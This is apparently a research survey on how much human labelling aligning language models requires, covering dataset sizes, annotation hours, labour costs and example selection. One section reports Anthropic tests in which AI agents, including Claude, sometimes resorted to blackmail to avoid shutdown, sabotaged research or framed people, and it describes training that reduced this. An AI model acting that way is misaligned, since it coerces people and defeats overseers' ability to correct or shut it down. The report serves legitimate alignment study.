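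Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They propose to measure how much information one must add to a model before it does a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

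The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of extra weights, and its length in bits includes all of these. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available.

By this measure, the results supported the hypothesis. On school maths problems, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, but much longer programs hardly improved on that. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

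This partly answers the critics, who had taken the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on how high the target score is. That seems right, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the version people usually take from LIMA. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because there is no agreed standard for what counts as a short program or a high score.

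A short program can still require a lot of labelling, because the measure counts only the finished program, not the data the researchers used to find it. Some of their programs were small sets of extra weights trained on a full dataset. Training on a subset of the examples is the most relevant approach for annotation, and it did best among programs of medium length. Prompts with a few worked examples did best among the shortest programs, so a team with only a handful of good examples may not need to fine-tune.

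### Examples that explain themselves

It is easier to change the format of a model's answers than to change its conduct when it has a reason to behave badly. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an AI agent faced an ethical dilemma in a fictional setting. For example, the agent might learn from company emails that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

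Language models wrote and filtered the training data in these experiments, so the study is evidence about dataset size and quality but not about how well human labelling works.

The researchers first tried the most direct approach, which was to train the model on examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situations as the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios, each offering the assistant an unethical way to reach its goal. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which a judge model confirmed that the assistant had not acted unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Filtering with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well.

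Next, they generated new responses with added instructions telling the model, for instance, to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses tended to discuss why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored that option. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

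The most efficient dataset was quite different from the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer without having to resist temptation itself.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as released) | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
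| The same approach with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set matched the 85-million-token set with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The broader result matters because training on near-copies of a test can stop the tested behaviour without fixing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the imitation scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

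Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps from the process that produced the advice set. Claude had drafted each question, revised it, drafted an answer and rewritten that answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Leaving out the question revisions raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a rise within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, eliminating nearly all of the benefit.

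This result seems important for hand-checking because the first 10,000 transcripts had all passed a check that the assistant behaved correctly, yet they had little effect. If this holds for human work, an annotator who improves each answer could be as useful as many annotators who only approve or reject them. Nobody has shown that human editing would have the same effect, but a small team could read 3 million tokens in full.

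The researchers also suggest why the original failure happened. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data on being helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats with no agentic tool use, where a model acts by, for example, sending emails or running commands. Chat data had been enough when people mostly used the models for chatting. The researchers think that in situations this data didn't cover, the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs, including the sinister ones in science fiction. As evidence, they point out that Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

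Two other experiments are consistent with this explanation. In one, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In the other, researchers added tool descriptions to the chats used for reinforcement learning, and scores on the misalignment tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

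However, the advice set was also chat-only and it worked, so a lack of tool use can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the older chats also lacked hard conflicts between a goal and a rule, or lacked good reasons for resolving them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their results, and they tested only two sizes of Claude model. Sonnet 4 was also already a capable assistant. Three million tokens corrected a fault in it, which is easier than building such an assistant from a pre-trained model.

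### How results change with the number of preference pairs

No study of preference pairs is as clear as LIMA. Recent studies cover a wide range of dataset sizes, but they use different models and measures, so their results do not form a single curve.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. The score measured how closely the output overlapped with a reference text, which is a crude test of preference training. After SFT, DPO on 65 or 97 pairs improved the score very slightly, and DPO on 325 pairs didn't improve it at all. The 325 pairs used only 65 different prompts, each with several rejected continuations, so they contained less variety than their number suggests.

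*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found no significant difference between training on 5,000 machine-built pairs and training on 20,000. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pooled five public datasets, used a language model to rate the prompts and a reward model to check the labels, and kept the pairs that did well. Their final selection of 190,000 pairs beat the best of the original datasets, which had about 270,000, on all eight models they tested.

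| Study | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | 65; 97; 325 | Gain over SFT of 0.28; 0.19; 0 points |
| *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* | 5,000; 15,000; 20,000 | Instruction-following score of 80.6; 80.9; 80.3 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, selected pairs | 170,000; 187,000; 190,000 | Average of 54.2; 55.4; 56.0 on 14 benchmarks |
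| Djuhera and colleagues, best original dataset | About 270,000 | Average of 54.0 on the same benchmarks |

The benchmark averages are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 50.1 before DPO. The researchers chose the added pairs to fill gaps, first in maths and code and then in following instructions. The last 3,000 pairs raised the average by 0.7 points, but there is little reason to expect 3,000 random pairs to do the same.

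Better data can also help when the number of pairs stays the same. *AIR* (2025) kept its dataset at 14,000 pairs and gained 5.3 points on average by changing the prompts, the way a model scored the answers and the choice of which answers to pair. That gain is larger than the difference in scores between any two dataset sizes in the table, although the benchmarks differ.

These studies leave a gap between a few hundred pairs and 5,000, the range where a small team would want to work. They also provide very little evidence about human labels. Even the half of HH-RLHF that was enough for Ultra-DPO contained about 85,000 human comparisons.

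People may need to supply more preference labels than demonstrations, because a choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information. If an annotator picks the more popular answer 84% of the time, as roughly estimated for InstructGPT's contractors, each label contains only about 0.37 bits. At that rate, it would take about 12,000 labels to supply the 4,358 bits that were enough to improve Olmo 3 at maths. This is only a rough comparison, since some behaviours need much less information and the answers may carry information of their own. But if the model wrote both answers, the annotator adds only the label, while someone writing a demonstration can add new information in every sentence.

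### What a small dataset can and cannot teach

Format and tone are the safest things to aim for with few examples. Besides the levelling-off at 60 to 100 examples, Zhou and colleagues found that as few as six examples could determine whether LIMA could produce text with a complex structure. But training on a narrow style can have drawbacks. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama assistant on 1,000 examples in a particular style. The model became better at following instructions in that style, generally worse at following instructions in others, and more likely to comply with harmful requests phrased in the style it had learned.

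Small datasets can also teach refusals, but not very reliably. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of fully or partly declining a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to miss intentions that users left implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

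Fine-tuning can also easily weaken an assistant's refusals. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning a Llama 2 assistant on the ordinary Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 0% to 20%. Restoring just the superficial part of its earlier training lowered the rate to 5%. So a team that fine-tunes an existing assistant on a few hundred demonstrations should check that it still refuses what it used to refuse, even if all the new examples are harmless.

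This kind of training is a poor way to teach a model new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one question about each of 100 news events that could not have been in its training data. The model then answered 65% of those questions correctly, but only 37% of questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist. Training the model on multi-step reasoning beforehand raised the second figure to 55%. That version reached 71% when the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

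The model also often made up details about the events. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which forcing new facts into a model at this stage made it fabricate more. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude learned the contents of its constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. They suspect that chats can teach the model to invent facts about a subject as well as state them. A team that wants its assistant to know about a new product would probably do better to put the manual in the prompt than to write 100 demonstrations about the product.

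A small dataset's effect outside the situations it covers is harder to predict. The 80 PALMS answers improved replies to questions that resembled none of them, and training Claude on advice to users changed how it acted as an agent. But LIMA did poorly in conversation until it was trained on some dialogues, and a large amount of chat training didn't keep Claude 4 from blackmail. Similarity of topic or format doesn't seem to predict whether the effect will carry over, so a developer has to test the trained model in each kind of situation where people will use it.

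## Hours and cost at each dataset size

Three people can each judge 500 preference pairs in about a week and a half, but a million pairs would take about 170 people a year. Both figures assume five minutes per judgement, though the actual time can range from half a minute to ten minutes, depending on how much annotators have to read and write.

### The basic estimate

The labour needed to label a set of pairs is

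hours = pairs × annotators per pair × minutes per judgement ÷ 60

If three annotators each spend five minutes on every pair, 500 pairs take 500 × 3 × 5 ÷ 60 = 125 hours. Converting hours to person-years requires assuming how many hours a day someone can label. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) limited its annotators, who looked for contradictions between scientific peer reviews, to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. At that limit, a person-year of 250 working days is 1,500 hours.

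| Pairs | Hours at 5 minutes | Person-years at 5 minutes | Hours at 57 seconds | Hours at 7 minutes | Hours at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 0.08 | 24 | 175 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 1.7 | 475 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 1,900 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| 200,000 | 50,000 | 33 | 9,500 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 167 | 47,500 | 350,000 | 500,000 |

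The last three columns use times from real annotation projects: short chats, long answers about documents, and code comparisons with written reasons.

### How long a judgement takes

The figure for short chats comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which logged 4,200 judgements by 32 professional annotators on conversations of three to five turns from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A judgement took about 57 seconds on average, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. At that speed, judging all 170,000 HH-RLHF comparisons once would take about 2,700 hours, or less than two person-years. A small team may therefore be able to recheck even a dataset of this size by hand if its texts are short.

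Crowdworkers can be even faster. *Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026), a walkthrough published by the recruitment platform Prolific, reports that 250 people judged 20 pairs each in an average of 11 minutes, or 33 seconds per pair. The aim was to make a model answer like a helpful pirate, and annotators only had to pick the more helpful answer.

At the other extreme, each comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. Annotators compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions about news stories, research papers and other documents.

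A team can estimate its annotation time from the length of its texts. In NVIDIA's dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the average pair has 2,638 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,695 characters each. At six characters per word, including the space, that is about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The average coding pair takes five minutes by the same calculation, and most people read code more slowly than prose. Annotators also had to write a short justification and could search the web to check facts. Five minutes per pair therefore seems reasonable for the answers chatbots now write, but optimistic for code.

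When a comparison is quick, asking people to explain their choice can multiply the time it takes. The pilots for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) suggested that people could give numerical ratings to about 90 pairs of code samples an hour but explain their preferences in writing for only six. In He, Qi and colleagues' study, spoken explanations raised the total time from one minute to about six.

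Detailed feedback can take little extra time when annotators already have to read closely. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators compare answers, highlight passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons for each. This took only 9% longer than comparison alone. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, which turned 277 annotated answers into 1,303 training pairs. In human evaluations, a Llama model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on plain comparisons. But no annotator judged whether each rewrite was an improvement, so a project that wants human labels on every pair would have to add that step.

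### Review, training and discarded work

The basic estimate covers only the labelling itself. A fuller version is

hours = P ÷ (1 − d) × (k × t + v) ÷ 60 + w × h

Here P is the number of usable pairs the project needs, d is the share it will discard, k is the number of annotators per pair and t is the minutes per judgement. The reviewer spends v minutes on each pair, and each of the w annotators needs h hours of training.

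Reviewing an annotation takes a substantial fraction of the time spent making it. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well search systems find text and images, annotators spent 10 minutes on each question and validators spent 4. For *ORCA* (2026), a test of translating data-science code, annotation took 20 minutes and validation 15 for simple tasks, and 90 and 60 minutes for whole projects.

The share of discarded work varies between datasets. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 preference judgements (16%), mostly because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or odd behaviour by annotators. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 23% of its examples for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers used only some of the workers' examples, which raised the cost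 to $93 per 100 usable examples. Local students, at $69, turned out to be cheaper.

Suppose a team wants 10,000 usable pairs and discards 15% of what it collects. Three annotators spend five minutes each on a pair and a reviewer spends three, for a total of 18 minutes per pair. Training 20 annotators for ten hours each adds 200 hours. The total is 10,000 ÷ 0.85 × 18 ÷ 60 + 200, or about 3,700 hours, which is about 50% more than the 2,500 hours needed for annotation alone with no discards.

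A large workforce finishes sooner, but training can add many more hours, and each person gets less practice. More than 6,400 people labelled the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, with three to five annotators per pair, for an average of about 20 to 30 judgements each. One hour of training per person would have taken more than 6,400 hours, compared with about 10,000 hours of labelling at three judgements per pair and five minutes per judgement. The original *HelpSteer* (2023) used only about 200 annotators for 37,120 rated answers.

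### Reading whole texts

To meet the standard that a person has read everything the model trains on, the relevant quantity is words rather than judgements. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute,

hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

The 3 million tokens of advice that corrected Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour would take 150 hours to read, or five weeks at six hours a day. The 85-million-token dataset that worked about equally well would take 4,250 hours, or nearly three person-years. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, at 750,000 tokens, would take less than 40 hours. Using fewer, better examples can therefore make it possible for one person to read the whole dataset.

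These are minimum times. Someone who reads at 250 words a minute will notice an insult or an obvious mistake, but probably won't check a dosage, run a piece of code or think through an ethical dilemma. A second reader would double the hours.

Checking every example by hand soon becomes unrealistic in reinforcement learning. Spending one minute on each of the roughly 1.5 million training episodes from the final phase of Claude Opus 5's training would have taken 25,000 hours, and episodes in which an agent writes and runs code can be very long.

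Writing demonstrations takes longer per example than comparing answers, but small sets are still manageable. Bhatia's participants rewrote a model's draft in about two minutes, and ten people finished 100 rewrites in 64 minutes. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), physicians in Bangladesh wrote reference answers to medical questions in two to three minutes and rated answers in about one. At two minutes each, 1,000 demonstrations would take 33 hours. Writing them from scratch would presumably take longer.

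### What the hours cost

Pay for this work varies widely. Bhatia paid crowdworkers about £15 ($20) an hour for rewriting answers, and less for choosing between them. On the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*), the median advertised rate for training AI was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical rates of $35 to $150. The table below applies three of these rates to the basic estimate and compares the resulting costs with the cost of three AI labels per pair at one cent each.

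| Pairs | People at $20 an hour | People at $50 an hour | People at $150 an hour | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,500 | $6,250 | $18,750 | $15 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $375,000 | $300 |
| 40,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $1,200 |
| 200,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5 million | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | $30,000 |

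At these rates, a human judgement costs $1.67 to $12.50, which fits Lambert's range of $1 to more than $10. The human figures cover only wages, so a company that buys through a vendor should expect to pay more.

Specialists' rates depend heavily on who hires them. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists each platform's median advertised rate in early December 2026. These medians ranged from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, from $20 to $141 for law, and from $30 to $110 for software. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At that rate, one five-minute judgement costs $33.

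Academic projects often pay much less for skilled work. *ORCA* paid data scientists with five to ten years of experience $24 an hour. The physicians who worked on *BanTMedQA* earned the equivalent of a few dollars an hour, somewhat more than an entry-level government physician earns in Bangladesh.

One cent is a rough middle figure for the price of an AI label. For labelling hate speech in TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reported a price of 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the cheapest model cost $0.00002 per prediction and the most expensive cost $0.28, a 14,000-fold difference.

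The most expensive models can cost nearly as much as crowdworkers on short, easy tasks. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers' labels cost £0.41 per example, while a single label would have cost about $0.36 from GPT-5.2 Pro and at most a quarter of a cent from a self-hosted model. None of these tasks involved comparing two chatbot answers. Longer texts cost more to label with either method, but the human cost probably rises more in dollars because people charge for reading time.

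Developers can also split a budget between human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives an example with $50,000, assuming that a human label costs 50 cents and an AI label guided by human examples costs 5 cents. The money would buy 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels plus 500,000 AI labels. At $20 an hour, 50 cents pays for 90 seconds of work, so the example assumes quick judgements.

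### Real projects beside the estimates

Actual projects show that the hours on paper and the time on the calendar can be very different.

| Project | Amount of data | People | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia | 1,000 pairs, five judgements each | 250 crowdworkers | 46 hours of work, finished in 2 hours 22 minutes |
| *Omni-Reward* | 3,725 preference examples for a test set, three labels each | Three PhD students | Not stated |
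| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week | Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers | About nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 pairs, three to five judgements each | More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions | Not stated |

The basic estimate for Bhatia's project is 417 hours, nine times the real figure, because the judgements were so quick. Judging by their weekly rate, Skywork's annotators labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs. They decided each label themselves, spending ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, but had considerable machine help. They could consult search engines and leading language models, which had already checked the answers to many factual questions in batches.

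For another comparison, students, crowdworkers and annotation companies recorded demonstrations of 22,000 computer tasks for *OpenCUA* (2025) over six months, at about ten tasks an hour. That is 2,200 hours of work for about $20,000, or $9 an hour. The developers spent about $12,000 more, mostly on having models write the reasoning that accompanied each recording.

Buying preference data from a vendor is a much larger commitment. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a fairly small contract costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Early batches help the buyer and vendor agree on what they want, and the buyer often discards a large part of them. At $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 would buy 50,000 to 500,000 labels before discards. Vendors favour large or prestigious customers, and buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

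One researcher can comfortably handle 500 pairs. Labelling each pair once at five minutes takes 42 hours, or seven working days, and two colleagues doing the same would supply the second and third labels. A team of ten could label 10,000 pairs three times in about two months, and 40,000 in about eight. The team would need more than three years for 200,000, so a contractor would be better suited to that size. If the pairs were short chats that took 57 seconds each, the same team could finish 200,000 in about eight months.

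The largest contracting companies have enough workers for even a million pairs. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports that Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. At $50 an hour, that would be 40,000 hours a day, so the whole workforce could supply the 250,000 hours needed in about a week. A shortage of people therefore no longer makes the task impractical, though few buyers would want to spend $12.5 million on wages, and doctors, lawyers and engineers aren't interchangeable.

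### Paying for the same labels again

Developers usually have to collect data more than once, because they need labels on the model's new answers as it changes. Lambert warns that data they can't use promptly tends to become outdated. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If a project needed 10,000 new pairs at each of 14 stages, the basic estimate would rise from 2,500 hours to 35,000, or about 23 person-years. The same number of AI labels at one cent each would cost $4,200.

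Demonstrations stay useful longer because developers can train a new base model on them no matter which model or person wrote them. But a change in policy can make either kind of data obsolete. For example, OpenAI reversed the priority of helpfulness and truthfulness between InstructGPT's training and its evaluation, so some of the old labels no longer matched the rules.

When a labelling rule changes, finding the affected labels can take as long as replacing them. Suppose a new rule changes the right answer for 20% of 10,000 pairs. If a reviewer takes three minutes to decide whether the rule applies to a pair, reviewing the whole set takes 500 hours. Making three new judgements on each of the 2,000 affected pairs takes another 500. The total adds up to 1,000 hours, or 40% of the original labelling time. A team can save much of this time by recording the topic of each pair and the rule the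 annotator applied, so it can search for the relevant pairs.

Relabelling also introduces changes unrelated to the new rule. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists drift during and after labelling as one reason preferences don't behave like fixed quantities. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Teams should probably also relabel a few pairs the new rule doesn't affect, to see how many labels would have changed anyway.

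### Fatigue and working conditions

Collecting as many judgements as possible each day may lower their quality. *MRMR* recommended no more than ten questions a day, which is less than two hours' work. He, Qi and colleagues let annotators stop after any batch of ten because explaining their choices took so much mental effort. At ten questions each a day, a team of ten would need 100 working days for 10,000 questions, even with one annotator per question.

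Commercial annotators often have less control over their hours. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI, describes Katya, a contractor whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined and was soon cancelled. When the company offered her another project, rating chatbot conversations, she worked until she had to sleep because she feared losing it too. Late judgements from such a session would look the same in the dataset as early ones.

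*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training time, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems facing US data workers. Unpaid training makes a project look cheaper, but it gives annotators a reason to skim the instructions. Paying per judgement also rewards them for reading less. Annotators for *When Reviews Disagree* earned an hourly wage instead, because some pairs of reviews took much longer than others.

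A manager can detect some of the resulting damage from the logged times. An annotator who judges a 1,000-word pair in 57 seconds would have to read more than 1,000 words a minute. Fifty-seven seconds is plausible for a short chat but not for an average HelpSteer3 pair, so a manager who sees it there should check the labels before paying for more.

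## Choosing which examples people label

One researcher can label 500 preference pairs in 42 hours, but the pool of unlabelled pairs may be a hundred times larger, so someone has to choose which 500 to label. The easiest way is to choose them at random. The alternative is active learning, which uses the current model to choose the examples whose labels would improve it most.

A developer can then use the labels in two ways. Small-set labelling means training only on the chosen examples, so people have judged all of the data. Mixed labelling means having people judge the cases that are hard for a model and letting the model label the rest. This provides far more training data, but the dataset is no longer fully hand-checked.

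### A few hundred expert labels at Google Ads

The most striking recent result for small-set labelling comes from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how they fine-tuned language models to recognise ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait. Policies change and new kinds of bad ads appear, so they wanted to be able to retrain with few labels. Their procedure has five steps:

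1. A language model with no training for the task reads a description of clickbait and labels every ad as clickbait or benign. It misses a lot of clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of real ads.
2. An algorithm sorts the ads within each group into clusters of similar ads. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model is probably confused.
3. In each overlap, the algorithm finds ads that are close neighbours but have opposite labels, and sends them to human experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
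4. The developers split the experts' labels at random, using one part to fine-tune the model and the other to test it.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round. The cycle stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

The first model's labels are used only to find confusing ads, not to train the fine-tuned model. Krause and Chang compared the results with those from training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, on two tasks of different difficulty, using two small Gemini models. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

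| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads used for training | 400 to 450 | About 250 |
| Experts' agreement with one another | .81 | .78 |
| Crowdworkers' agreement with experts | .59 | .41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | .36 | .23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | .56 | .38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | .24 | .13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | .25 | .13 |

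The larger model improved considerably but remained well short of the experts. The smaller one did not improve, but it needed only a few hundred labels to match the quality it had reached with 100,000 crowd labels. Including the test examples, experts labelled about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one. With two experts per ad and a minute per judgement, 650 ads would take about 22 hours of expert time.

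It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ads. The expert set also had better labels, and about 40% of its ads broke the policy, compared with about 5% in the crowd set. A useful control would have been a few hundred ads, chosen at random or balanced between the two classes, and labelled by the same experts. Label quality probably mattered a lot, since Krause and Chang report that experts need to agree at a kappa above .8 for the method to beat crowd labels reliably. The method succeeded on the harder task at .78, so .8 isn't a sharp cut-off.

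The experiment also provides little evidence about training an assistant. The model only had to sort ads into two classes, and a few hundred borderline ads can show fairly well where the boundary is. An assistant asked how to get wine out of a sweater has to write a whole answer, which can be good or bad in many ways. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is probably a narrow rule, such as when to refuse a certain kind of request.

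### Choosing among preference pairs

For preference pairs, active learning has produced much less consistent results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with DPO on newly written answers, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection method first picked the prompts for which the policy was least certain what to write, and then, among the answers to those prompts, the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. Other language models and reward models labelled the pairs.

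Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each of its cycles took about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in the harmlessness tests, random selection consistently won more comparisons, though active selection better preserved the models' scores on general benchmarks. The clearest benefit of active selection was for Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed in training. With two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of about 10 and 12 points on the benchmarks when trained on random pairs, but almost nothing with active selection.

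Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's current answers are already varied and informative enough for random selection to work well. But they tested only one other method, which tends to choose pairs where the policy already strongly favours one answer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which found large savings with a simulated annotator, did nearly the opposite and chose pairs on which its predictors disagreed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many methods use selection criteria from classical experimental design that don't suit preferences. Their own algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. So the criterion seems to matter, and a team without evidence for a particular one should probably start with random pairs.

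Researchers have also studied which pairs help once they have labels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a dataset and measured the DPO loss on each pair in the other half. A high loss means a model trained on similar data still ranks the wrong answer higher. Leaving out these difficult pairs improved all four models tested, and including them lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Larger models could handle more of them. The best share of the data to keep, starting from the easiest pairs, was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

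To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. The model did no better, so they concluded that label errors weren't the main problem. The result rules out that nearly all of those labels were wrong, but about half of them could have been. Reversing them all would then have introduced as many errors as it fixed, and the result would have looked much the same.

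Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the value of each pair more directly. They estimated a pair's influence as

influence(pair) ≈ g(validation) · g(pair)

where g(pair) is the gradient of the DPO loss on that pair, g(validation) is the average gradient on a held-out set of pairs, and the dot is the inner product. The influence is large and positive if training on the pair would move the model's parameters in a direction that also reduces the loss on the held-out pairs.

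Training worked best on the middle third of pairs, ranked by influence. The lowest third made the model worse at ranking held-out pairs, and the highest third led to overfitting. Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours even for a model with a billion parameters, so the researchers developed an approximation that took five minutes. Training only on the pairs it selected, which were 50% to 64% of the total, raised win rates by about 14% on average compared with training on all of them. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 84.0% when trained on the selected pairs, 77.6% when trained on all of them and 64.3% when trained on the discarded ones.

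The selected pairs also differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than across families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model being trained, and that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Filtering by GPT-4's quality scores, which ignores the model being trained, lowered one Qwen model's win rate on one benchmark from 62% to 52%. If the same is true of human labels, a set chosen for one model may suit a later one less well. But this hasn't been shown, because the pairs in this study came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI feedback.

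These selection methods save computing time but not annotators' time, because a team can't calculate a pair's loss or influence in the usual way until someone has labelled which answer is better. A team that expects to keep 64% of its pairs has to label about 1,560 for every 1,000 it trains on.

### What goes wrong when people label only hard cases

Examples that confuse a model often confuse people too. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a pool are easy and 20% are hard, and two annotators agree on 95% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the hard ones. They would agree on 88% of a random sample. If annotators choose independently and pairs within each group are equally hard, about 8% of the labels in that sample would differ from the one most annotators would choose. In a set of only hard pairs, 28% would. Using the majority label from three annotators would reduce this to 19%, but would take three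 times the labour. Such disagreement on hard pairs may be why the Google Ads method needed experts who agreed so closely.

Hard cases also tend to come in groups. If a model is unsure which detergents damage wool, its 20 most uncertain pairs might all be about detergent, and labelling more than a few of them would add little. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026), in *Introducing GIST*, address this by requiring a minimum distance between any two selected examples. The algorithm repeatedly picks the most useful remaining example and rules out everything too close to it. It does this for many different distances and keeps the best result, which is guaranteed to score at least half as high as the best possible selection on a combined measure of usefulness and variety.

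In image classification, GIST did better than both random selection and picking the images the model was most uncertain about. The gain may not carry over to assistants, but applying a distance rule to prompts takes little compute and doesn't require any labels.

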